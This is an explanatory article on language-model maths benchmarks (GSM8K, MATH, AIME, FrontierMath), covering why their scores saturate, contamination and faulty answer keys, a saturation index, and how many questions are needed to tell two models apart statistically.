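# Why broad maths benchmarks saturate, and what narrow, skill-specific question sets can measure

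## What does a score on a maths benchmark tell you?

A maths benchmark is a fixed set of maths questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it to compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's result is usually one number, the percentage of questions it answered correctly. Skuse notes in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that maths became a popular testing ground partly because a program can check the answers, without subjective judgement or expensive experiments.

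The best-known maths benchmarks no longer separate the best models, whose scores are now close together near the top of the scale. Researchers call this saturation. One proposed remedy is to write hundreds or thousands of questions on a single skill, such as finding integrals, instead of spreading them over many topics. Whether that would help depends on what a benchmark score measures.

### From an answer to a score

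In one question from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. A good solution halves 48 to get 24, then adds the two months to get 72. The grading program checks only the final answer.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and uses GSM8K to show how such a test is structured. GSM8K is meant to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Nobody can observe that ability directly, so the test uses a task (giving short answers to school word problems) and a metric (whether each answer matches the stored one). Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how well the task and metric track the ability. If they track it poorly, a model can score very well and still lack the ability.

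Exact matching is the most common metric, used for at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of the benchmarks in that review. It is trivial for whole numbers but takes some work for algebra, because the same answer can be written in many ways. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) required models to put the final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box, so that a program could find it. The program ignores harmless differences, so it accepts 0.5 for 1/2, allows units or no units, and counts 4(x+1)(x−1) as the same answer as 4(x−1)(x+1).

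Harder problems have messier answers, and rules like these start to fail. MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich that tests models on newly published problems, wrote a parser to turn each answer into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and used SymPy to test whether it equalled the reference answer. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (*MathArena*, 2025) also had a language model judge the same answers, and inspected by hand every case where the parser and the judge disagreed. They did this because their competitions are short, and misgrading one question out of 30 lowers a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

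By August 2026 the parser needed so much manual help that the team gave the whole job to a language model. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) re-graded earlier editions of their final-answer benchmark this way in *Beyond Benchmarks*, and the new judge agreed with the true label on 99.65% of responses. Comparing final answers is therefore no longer a serious source of error.

A larger weakness is that the benchmark grades only the final answer. A model that guesses correctly, or whose two mistakes cancel out, gets the same point as a model that solved the problem. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, reports that when solutions were labelled by the final answer alone, some correct answers came from flawed reasoning. The stored answer can also be wrong, in which case the benchmark marks a correct answer wrong.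 The same paper estimates that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems had errors serious enough to break them. Research-level questions are much harder to write without errors. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the research group in June 2026 corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems then in its FrontierMath benchmark.

A score also depends on the conditions of the test. On FrontierMath, a model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens (word fragments) on each problem. Dekoninck and colleagues report that prompts, limits on tools and failed connections to a provider's servers can all change a score substantially. They try to reproduce the provider's own figure before they publish theirs.

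A model's score can depend on whether it writes out its working before it answers. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on GSM8K. It solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps first, and 5.2% when it had to give the answer straight away. In 2021 it was unclear whether this was a general rule, because Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models were less accurate on MATH when they wrote a solution first. Writing out the steps now looks like it helps in general. Developers train some language models, called reasoning models, to produce long working before they answer, and in 2025 MathArena left all other models off its leaderboard because they consistently did worse.

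### The main tests

Four benchmarks, and a subset of one of them, come up constantly in arguments about maths scores.

| Benchmark | Size | Level | Answer format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 1,319 test questions | Grade-school word problems, 2 to 8 steps each | A number |
| MATH | 5,000 test questions | High-school competitions, seven subjects | A boxed number or expression |
| MATH-500 | 500 of the MATH test questions | As MATH | As MATH |
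| AIME | 30 questions a year | Qualifying exam for the US olympiad | An integer from 0 to 999 |
| FrontierMath | 338 questions | Undergraduate to research | A Python function that returns the answer |

GSM8K's questions require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and Cobbe and colleagues intended a bright middle-school student to be able to solve all of them. The dataset's Hugging Face page, *Grade School Math 8K*, lists 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions. Developers can train a model on the training questions, but only the test questions count towards its score.

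MATH is much harder. One of its easier problems asks how many different pairs can be chosen from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is seven. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 and missed the other two because of arithmetic slips.

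MATH-500 exists because OpenAI researchers needed more training problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into the training set and kept 500, picked uniformly at random, for evaluation. Those 500 have roughly the same mix of subjects and difficulty as the full test set, and other researchers adopted them as a substitute that takes less compute to run.

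The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is an exam for school students that AI researchers also use as a benchmark. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) invites the top scorers from its easier competitions to sit 15 questions in three hours. It sets two versions a year, which together make up the benchmark's 30 questions. Each question has a thousand possible answers, so blind guessing earns almost nothing.

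FrontierMath is the only one of the four that mathematicians wrote to be very hard for AI. The 295 problems in its Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the 43 in Tier 4 are at research level, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI has published twelve of the problems and keeps the rest private.

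Some benchmarks keep their questions private to prevent contamination, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, describe as the leaking of data that closely resembles benchmark questions into a model's training data. A model that has seen a question before may be remembering the answer. Balunovic and colleagues also count it as contamination when developers use a benchmark's score to choose between versions of a model or to tune its settings. MATH and past AIME papers are more exposed than private questions because old competition papers are widely available online. Privacy also has drawbacks, because outsiders cannot check the results and access may be uneven. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

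### Why the score is an estimate

The benchmark's 1,319 questions stand in for all the questions of that kind that someone could have written, and the score is useful for what it suggests about how the model would do on those. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) turns this idea into a method. It treats the questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen pool, and the benchmark score as an estimate of the score the model would get on the whole pool. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score.

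The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the unlimited supply. When every answer is simply right or wrong, Miller's formula for it is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. Suppose a model gets 27 of the 30 AIME questions right, which is 90%. Then p(1 − p) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Dividing by 30 gives 0.003, and the square root of that is about 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. That makes it 90%, plus or minus about 11 points.

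The top of that interval is slightly over 100%, which is impossible. The formula is an approximation that gets worse with few questions and a score near the end of the scale. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative for such cases, runs from about 74% to 97%. By either calculation, a score of 27 out of 30 is compatible with failing one AIME-type question in five or one in twenty. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores.

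A score of 27 out of 30 can describe a model's performance on those 30 questions or estimate its performance on similar ones. *New Report* (NIST, 2026), a notice from the US standards institute, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second, which covers the wider universe of similar questions, "generalized accuracy". One model can be significantly better than another in benchmark accuracy while the evidence doesn't settle which has the higher generalized accuracy. Most people who quote a score want to say something about a model's ability beyond the particular questions in the set, so they need the generalized figure and its wider margin of error.

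The margin of error accounts only for chance in drawing questions at random, and Bean and colleagues found random sampling in only 17.1% of benchmarks. Writing questions by hand or reusing an existing exam is more common. For example, students sit the AIME without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that results on such questions would not predict performance with larger numbers. Adding a thousand AIME questions would make the standard error much smaller, but the score would still only measure performance on AIME-type problems.

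### The case for narrow benchmarks

A benchmark score measures performance on a particular set of questions, which can cover a wide or narrow range of mathematics. A skill is a kind of mathematical task narrow enough that its questions call for the same techniques. Integrating x·eˣ and integrating x·cos x belong to one skill because both can be done by integration by parts, while counting pairs of marbles belongs to another. A broad benchmark spreads its questions over many topics or skills and reports one overall score. MATH, for example, covers seven subjects, and FrontierMath covers most of the major branches of modern mathematics. A narrow benchmark puts all its questions on one skill or a few closely related ones. GSM8K is hard to classify because its arithmetic is very narrow but its stories, which Cobbe and colleagues deliberately made as varied as they could, are not.

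*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2026) argues for narrow benchmarks and introduces one for symbolic mathematics, meaning tasks such as integrals, limits and differential equations that are not posed as word problems. It makes four criticisms of existing benchmarks.

Shalyt and colleagues argue that GSM8K and MATH once drove progress, but that both stay below university level and the leading models have saturated them. Many other popular benchmarks are multiple-choice, which they call "an unrealistic setting which artificially lowers the difficulty". In their view, word problems mix two challenges: building a mathematical expression from a text, and then solving it. When a model gets a word problem wrong, the score does not show which of the two it failed at, so it is a poor guide to skill in symbolic manipulation alone.

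A benchmark that aims to cover many topics has room for only a few questions on each, too few for reliable statistics about any one skill. Shalyt and colleagues give the example of MathBench, a broad benchmark in which only 4% of the questions are university-level mathematics in English. They argue that making a broad test harder does not solve this, because a FrontierMath problem requires great proficiency in many skills at once, so a failure is weak evidence about any particular skill. Older tests of symbolic mathematics exist, including one with 5,000 test problems, but Shalyt and colleagues consider most of those problems basic.

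Evidence for one of these four claims does little to support the others. If saturation were the only problem, a harder broad benchmark would fix it. The objection to multiple choice doesn't apply to any of the tests in the table above, because they all require the model to produce its own answer. A broad benchmark could also leave out the stories. Only the claim about questions per skill is an argument against breadth itself. That claim is in some tension with the view of Dekoninck and colleagues, who criticise today's static benchmarks for being "often narrow in scope", though they mostly mean tests limited to a single type of task, such as giving a final answer. The claims therefore have to be tested one by one, starting with saturation.

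## Why have broad maths benchmarks filled up one after another?

Saturation is the easiest of the four complaints to check, because developers publish their scores and the dates are on record.

When Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH in March 2021, the models they tested got between 3% and 7% of the problems right, and the large models did only a little better than the small ones. Extrapolating that trend, they estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, far more than anyone could build. Google's Minerva, with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters, reached 50% in June 2022. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, reached 94.8% in September 2024. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, lists top-five scores on MATH-500 from 98.2% to 99.2%, a difference of five answers out of 500.

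GSM8K filled up faster. The best system that Cobbe and colleagues tried in 2021 wrote 100 solutions to each problem and used a second trained model to choose among them. It solved about 55%. They estimated that, if the trend they saw continued, a model working without the second one would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80%. GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023, by OpenAI's own figures. Both forecasts varied the size of the model and held the training method fixed, but developers changed the method. They trained models on much more mathematical text, had them write out their working, and later rewarded them for working that led to correct answers.

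The AIME has new questions every year, so last year's score doesn't carry over. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o averaged 12% on the 2024 papers and that o1 got 74% with one attempt per problem. In December 2025 it reported 100% for GPT-5.2 on the 2025 papers, without tools. Some months earlier, Epoch AI had broken the 2025 results down by difficulty. Several models scored above 95% on problems 1 to 13 of each paper, so 26 of the 30 questions could no longer separate the best models. On the other four, problems 14 and 15 of each paper, the best score was GPT-5's 69%. MathArena ran each problem four times, so 69% means 11 correct attempts out of 16, and GPT-5 solved each of the four problems at least once.

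### FrontierMath's two years

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 because tests like GSM8K and MATH were becoming less able to separate the leading models. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, those models at first solved under 2% of the problems, and Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who looked at some of the hardest ones, thought that Tier 3 might hold AI up for several years.

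Reasoning models began to make progress, and in July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4. Its 50 problems came mostly from professors and postdocs, each of whom spent weeks on a small piece of research and then turned it into a question with a checkable answer. The top score at launch was about 5%. All the models together had solved three problems, and even those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but poorly justified. Epoch AI wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

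The scores then climbed quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro in the autumn of 2025. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro in early 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% that spring. After Epoch AI revised the problems in June, 量子位 reported 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI scores models on the 41 Tier 4 problems that it keeps private, so Astra's 97.6% means it missed one. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the figure to 98% and uses the word "saturates".

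Epoch AI drew the same conclusion in September 2026, as 量子位 reported on the 12th, after Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved if any run of any model has got it right, so this pooled figure is always at least as high as any single score. When GPT-5.4 Pro stood at 38%, the pooled figure was 42%, or 20 of the 48 private problems at the time. Astra scored 97.6% in its own run, so the two measures now differ little.

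| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 6.9% (March 2021) | 94.8%, o1 (September 2024) | 42 months |
| GSM8K | about 55% (October 2021) | 92%, GPT-4 (March 2023) | 17 months |
| AIME | 12%, GPT-4o (reported September 2024, on the 2024 papers) | 100%, GPT-5.2 (December 2025, on the 2025 papers) | 15 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026, on revised problems) | 14 months |

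The rows are not strictly comparable, since the AIME papers and the Tier 4 problems changed in between. But FrontierMath was meant to last, and scores on its hardest tier rose from near zero to near the maximum in a third of the time that MATH took.

### How much of it is real

Most of the rise reflects models that are better at mathematics. The cleanest evidence comes from questions that no model could have met in training. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was one such test. Epoch AI records that certain experimental models, Google's Deep Think among them, solved five of its six problems. Open research problems are better still, because there is no answer to leak. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, mention several that fell in 2026, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI system disproved in May, and the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, to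 which Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in July that Claude Fable 5 had helped to find. (Their own benchmark of 68 open problems is far from full: Astra solved 3% of it and four other systems solved none.)

A rising score can include answers that a model reached by a shortcut the question was not meant to allow. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, it seemed at first to have found a 2011 preprint that removed much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Other cases point the opposite way. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. The last Tier 4 problem to be solved was by Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University. Pantone told Epoch AI's followers that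 earlier AI attempts had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to the one he had in mind.

### Leaked questions

When a benchmark score looks too good, people usually suspect contamination. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and there are many copies of it on the web. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues tested for contamination by building a new version of the benchmark, called GSM1k.

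GSM1k is a set of 1,205 new word problems that people wrote without any help from language models. It was designed to match GSM8K on how often humans solve the problems, how many steps a solution takes and how large the answers are. The same models were then tested on both sets. A model that has really learned school arithmetic should do about equally well on the two, while one that has partly memorised GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k.

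The largest drops were about 8 percentage points. Several model families, notably Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, did worse on the new questions at almost every model size. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues also measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K questions, a rough sign that the model had seen them before. Models that found the text more probable tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This is consistent with partial memorisation, though it leaves most of the variation between models unexplained.

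So contamination was real, but it doesn't explain why the top of the scale filled up, since the models at the top barely lost anything on fresh questions. Its effect was on the models below them. Adding up to 8 points to a weaker model's score brings it closer to the leaders, and that makes a benchmark look full sooner than it should. (GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K questions, probes a related weakness.)

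Later evidence is mixed. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, whose questions had been online for some time when they tested models on them, but the best models also did well on harder competitions held after those models came out. OpenAI has 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems in FrontierMath, along with their solutions, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from that access, they should do better on the 28. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%), and Epoch AI concluded that there was no evidence of over-fitting. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20, a difference that Epoch AI reports as not statistically significant.

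This check is weaker than it looks because the 20 problems that Epoch AI holds back may be easier, which could hide a modest benefit from having access to the other 28. Comparing OpenAI's models with other companies' models on the same split would be a better test, since those companies have never had the 28. Still, a large benefit seems unlikely given these numbers.

### Wrong answer keys

A benchmark can also fill up below 100% because some of its stored answers are wrong. If a fraction w of them are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 1 − w, and a model that is right with probability a on each question scores about a(1 − w).

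If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong (w = 3%), a model that is right 99% of the time scores 96.0%, and one that is right 99.9% of the time scores 96.9%. The second model makes a tenth as many mistakes but scores less than one point higher. Good models therefore all score just under 97%, and a reader who doesn't know about the errors will assume that they have three points left to gain. A score above 97% is suspicious, because the model must be reproducing some of the wrong answers. It may have memorised them or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

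Some GSM8K questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues made cleaned-up "platinum" versions of parts of 15 benchmarks, then cleaned up the whole GSM8K test set. They ran several leading models on all 1,319 questions and inspected by hand the 219 that at least one model answered differently from the key. They kept 99 as they were, corrected the answers to 10 and removed 110, mostly because the wording was ambiguous.

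Ten wrong answers are under 1% of the test, consistent with Cobbe and colleagues' estimate that fewer than 2% of problems had serious errors. The ambiguous questions were the larger problem, and counting only wrong answers would miss most of them.

Cleaning the test separated two models that had previously tied. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, which Vendrow and colleagues ran with extended thinking switched on, had each made 45 errors on the original test. On the 1,209 cleaned questions, Claude made 2 errors and Llama made 17. If the models were equally good, each of those 19 errors would be equally likely to come from either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

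Nearly all of Claude's apparent mistakes on GSM8K were on questions that Vendrow and colleagues later fixed or removed, so some of what people called saturation was noise in the answer key. But cleaning the test made it useful for comparing perhaps only one more generation of models, because a model with 2 errors in 1,209 questions leaves its successors almost no room to improve.

When cleaning the benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues looked only at questions where some model disagreed with the answer key. If the key was wrong and every model gave the same wrong answer, the question stayed in. This method therefore removes errors that lower models' scores but leaves in errors that raise every model's score.

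At least one odd question remained in the commonly used GSM8K benchmark. Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter, *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, shows one that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong. The newsletter describes it as something of a trick question, probably by accident, and notes that people get it wrong too.

### The FrontierMath audit

Early on, Epoch AI had mathematicians review a random sample of FrontierMath problems for a second time. They found errors in about 1 in 20, a rate Epoch AI considered comparable to that of other major benchmarks.

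That estimate was much too low. According to 量子位, OpenAI found more errors than it expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI started its own audit. Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked. In May 2026 it announced that the AI reviewers had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. It ultimately corrected or removed 147 problems, 42% of the total. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the audit corrected 123 and removed 5 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 of the 50 in Tier 4.

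Expert peer reviewers had passed these problems, and a second set of experts had then passed most of the sample. The gap between 5% and 42% probably arose because a specialist who reads a long solution and finds each step plausible can easily miss a slip. The AI systems had become good enough at these problems to find such mistakes by working through each problem from scratch many times and comparing their results with the stored answer.

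If a third of the keys were fatally wrong, a perfect model would have scored only about 67% on the old version. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, which predates the audit, pooled 127 runs of various models, counted which problems any of them had ever solved, and found that more attempts were adding very little. GPT-5's 32 runs together solved 46% of the problems, including only one that no other run had solved. Some of the remaining problems were surely too hard, but others may have had an answer key that no correct solution could match, in which case more runs would not have helped. The paper's estimated limit and the 67% ceiling are both just under 70%, which may be a coincidence.

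Correcting an error in an answer key raises the score of every model whose right answer had been marked wrong. This happened on a small scale in early 2026, when Epoch AI noticed faults in two Tier 4 problems while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro. It raised the scores of five model versions whose answers to one or both problems should have counted.

Part of the rise in Tier 4 scores in 2026, from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 83%, must be a real gain in ability, but the audit could account for much of it. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems on the old version. The audit removed seven problems, leaving 41, and changed the answer keys for twelve of those. If all 18 solved problems survived, the same answers would now score 18 out of 41, or 44%. If GPT-5.4 Pro had also been right on all twelve problems whose keys changed, it would score 30 out of 41, or 73%, which is still below GPT-5.6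 Sol's score.

### A study of 60 benchmarks

MATH, GSM8K, the AIME and FrontierMath are only four cases, and people have suggested many reasons why benchmarks fill up, such as public questions, multiple-choice answers, template-written questions and popularity. Akhtar and colleagues tried to separate these reasons. Starting from 61 reports that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published between 2022 and late 2025, they collected 60 text-only benchmarks that developers use and had 23 researchers record each one's properties and top five scores. Seven of the 60 are maths tests, including GSM8K, MATH-500, the 2025 AIME and FrontierMath.

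Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated, since a new kind of model might spread the scores out again. They deliberately leave human performance out of the definition because models can pass the human level and still differ from one another.

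To turn this into a number they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, and divide the gap between them by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

Here m is the effective number of questions. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high". An index of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors.

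By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. In a regression on all the recorded properties together, two consistently predicted the index. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and larger ones were less saturated. Saturation was not reliably related to whether the questions were public or private, whether they used templates, or whether models picked answers from a list or wrote their own.

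The result on answer format is fairly solid, since Akhtar and colleagues compared 28 benchmarks with closed answers against 31 with open ones, and the two groups were of similar age. It also fits the maths record, where all the tests that filled up require a model to produce its own answer. The result on private questions is much weaker, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out even a large effect. FrontierMath shows that a test can fill up even when its questions are private, but not how much sooner it would have filled up if they had been public.

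Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those older than five years, but the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues think that developers optimise against a fixed target year after year until the scores converge, though they say that their data can't establish the cause. The same pattern could also arise because people wrote the older tests for weaker models, so the tests are easy for today's models. Tier 4 lasted 14 months, which suggests that, for maths at least, a test's age matters less than how fast the models are improving.

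Expert-written benchmarks held up better than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. FrontierMath was as expert-written as a benchmark can be.

### Testing the index

The finding about test size needs more care because size is part of the formula. Adding questions increases m, which shrinks the standard error, raises R and lowers the index, even if every model's score stays the same.

Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of questions by default. If the best model on a benchmark scores 99% and the fifth-best scores 98%, the index is 0.97 with 100 questions (m = 10), 0.71 with 10,000 (m = 100) and 0.34 with 100,000, even though the models and the difficulty of the questions are the same. So some of the link between size and saturation comes from the formula, and it would appear even if large and small benchmarks filled up at the same rate. Repeating the regression with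 m fixed at 1, which removes size from the formula, would show how much of the link is left.

The arithmetic reflects the fact that a larger test can detect smaller differences. Miller's formula already gives this result about sampling, so counting it again as something learned from 60 benchmarks would be a mistake.

The square root also greatly reduces resolution by turning GSM8K's 1,319 questions into about 36. Here is how that affects the index for scores of 99% and 98% on a test of that size.

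| Setting | Effective questions | R | Index | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default (square root of n) | 36 | 0.35 | 0.88 | High |
| Ordinary standard error (n itself) | 1,319 | 2.11 | 0.01 | Low |

With the ordinary standard error, the gap is barely statistically significant at the 95% level, but with the default the benchmark counts as highly saturated. The same happens with real scores on MATH-500. The top score is 99.2% and the fifth is 98.2%, which gives an index of 0.92 ("very high") with the default and 0.14 ("low") with the ordinary standard error.

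Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and a handful of enormous ones would otherwise dominate. Some damping is also reasonable because leaderboards run their tests under different conditions, which adds uncertainty that does not shrink as the number of questions grows. Switching to the ordinary standard error leaves the order of the benchmarks, from least to most saturated, much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks keep the same label. The ranking is therefore usable, but the headline count of 29 out of 60 depends heavily on the choice of the square root.

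The index also does not distinguish a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved from one they can barely do. The formula treats a score of 99% exactly like a score of 1%, so a benchmark on which the best models get 2% and 1% also has an index of 0.88. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling, and they warn that a cluster of low scores should not count as a solved task. Some of the 29 could therefore be stagnated in their sense of the word. The index is best read next to the scores themselves when deciding whether a maths benchmark is still useful.

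### Was breadth to blame?

This evidence doesn't show that breadth causes saturation, because the regression didn't include the number of topics. Akhtar and colleagues consider breadth a protection because a test spanning many abilities is harder to over-fit, but they base this on a few examples and don't test it. They advise designers to use more or harder questions and to report results for separate subskills, and a broad benchmark could do both.

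Epoch AI's newsletter attributes saturation to features that the classic tests share: text-only questions, answers that are easy to grade, tasks that take an expert hours at most, and experts who still outperform models. That description covers GSM8K, MATH, the AIME and most of FrontierMath, but it also covers a set of a thousand integrals. If the newsletter is right, limiting a benchmark to one skill won't stop it from filling up. Once models can do nearly every integral in the set, their scores will bunch at the top, as they did on MATH.

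## How many questions does it take to tell two models apart?

A large enough test can rank even models with very similar scores. The number of questions needed depends mostly on how far apart the scores are and how hard the questions are for those models.

The standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) covers one model's score, but a gap between two scores contains the error of both. If the models answered different questions, or if only their overall scores are public, the standard error of the gap is

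√( SE_A² + SE_B² )

In Miller's running example, two invented models called Galleon and Dreadnought take several tests. On the 5,000 questions of MATH, Galleon scores 65.5% and Dreadnought 63.0%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the 2.5-point gap has a standard error of about 1.0 point and a 95% interval from 0.6 to 4.4 points. Dreadnought has a larger lead of 3.1 points on HumanEval, but that test has only 164 coding problems, so the interval runs from about −5 to +11 points. Because this interval includes zero, the result doesn't show that Dreadnought is better at coding.

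### Giving both models the same questions

Those intervals are wider than they need to be, because both models answered the same questions. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall together and the gap between them hardly changes.

A paired comparison uses this. On each question, the difference between the models is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The analyst averages these differences and calculates the standard error of that average, which equals

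√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B )

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across the questions. With no correlation this is the unpaired formula. Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 for Galleon and Dreadnought on MATH, which cuts the standard error of the gap from 0.96 to 0.68 points and narrows the interval to between 1.2 and 3.8.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. The variance of the difference on a single question is therefore about p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. An unpaired comparison has twice that variance, so pairing roughly halves the number of questions needed. Wang speculates that the pattern is so regular because developers train their models on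 similar data with similar methods.

Pairing requires the results for each question, but companies often publish only overall scores. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, had only the overall scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Nine models make 36 pairs, and with that many comparisons some gaps will look significant by chance, so Chandrahas applied a correction that sets a stricter threshold. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were then not significant, even though MMLU has more than ten times as many questions as GSM8K.

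Chandrahas had to use the unpaired method and notes that a paired one could only have reduced the number of failures. If Wang's rule holds for these models, the paired standard errors would be about 30% smaller and all three gaps would pass easily. The ranking was probably right, but the published numbers weren't enough to show it.

### Asking each question more than once

A language model can give a different answer each time it gets the same question. If it solves a certain problem 70% of the time, a single attempt records either 0 or 1. Its score therefore varies for two reasons, the choice of questions and the luck of each answer. Miller writes the variance of the score as

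( Var(x) + E[σ²] ) / n

where x is the model's success rate on a question, Var(x) is how much that rate varies between questions, and E[σ²] is the average variance of the answers to one question. Averaging K answers to each question divides the second term by K and leaves the first alone.

If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variation between questions remains.

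Repeating each question helps more in a paired comparison. Pairing already removes much of the variation between questions, but not the random variation in the answers, which is independent between the two models. Wang measured both parts on MATH-500 using about 1,000 answers per question from each model. For the gap between two models, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half of that due to the answers. If it is exactly half, the answers account for four fifths of the variance, and removing that variance by averaging many answers per question makes 500 questions as informative as 2,500 questions answered once.

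Wang calculates that two models that each solve about half the problems in HumanEval must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem to reach significance. Either pairing the results or averaging over several answers per problem lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

New questions, when available, are still better than repeats because each one reduces both kinds of noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated different ways of allocating a fixed number of model calls on MMLU. Asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from using the calls on new questions first. Repeats are worthwhile when questions are scarce, as in the AIME or FrontierMath's Tier 4.

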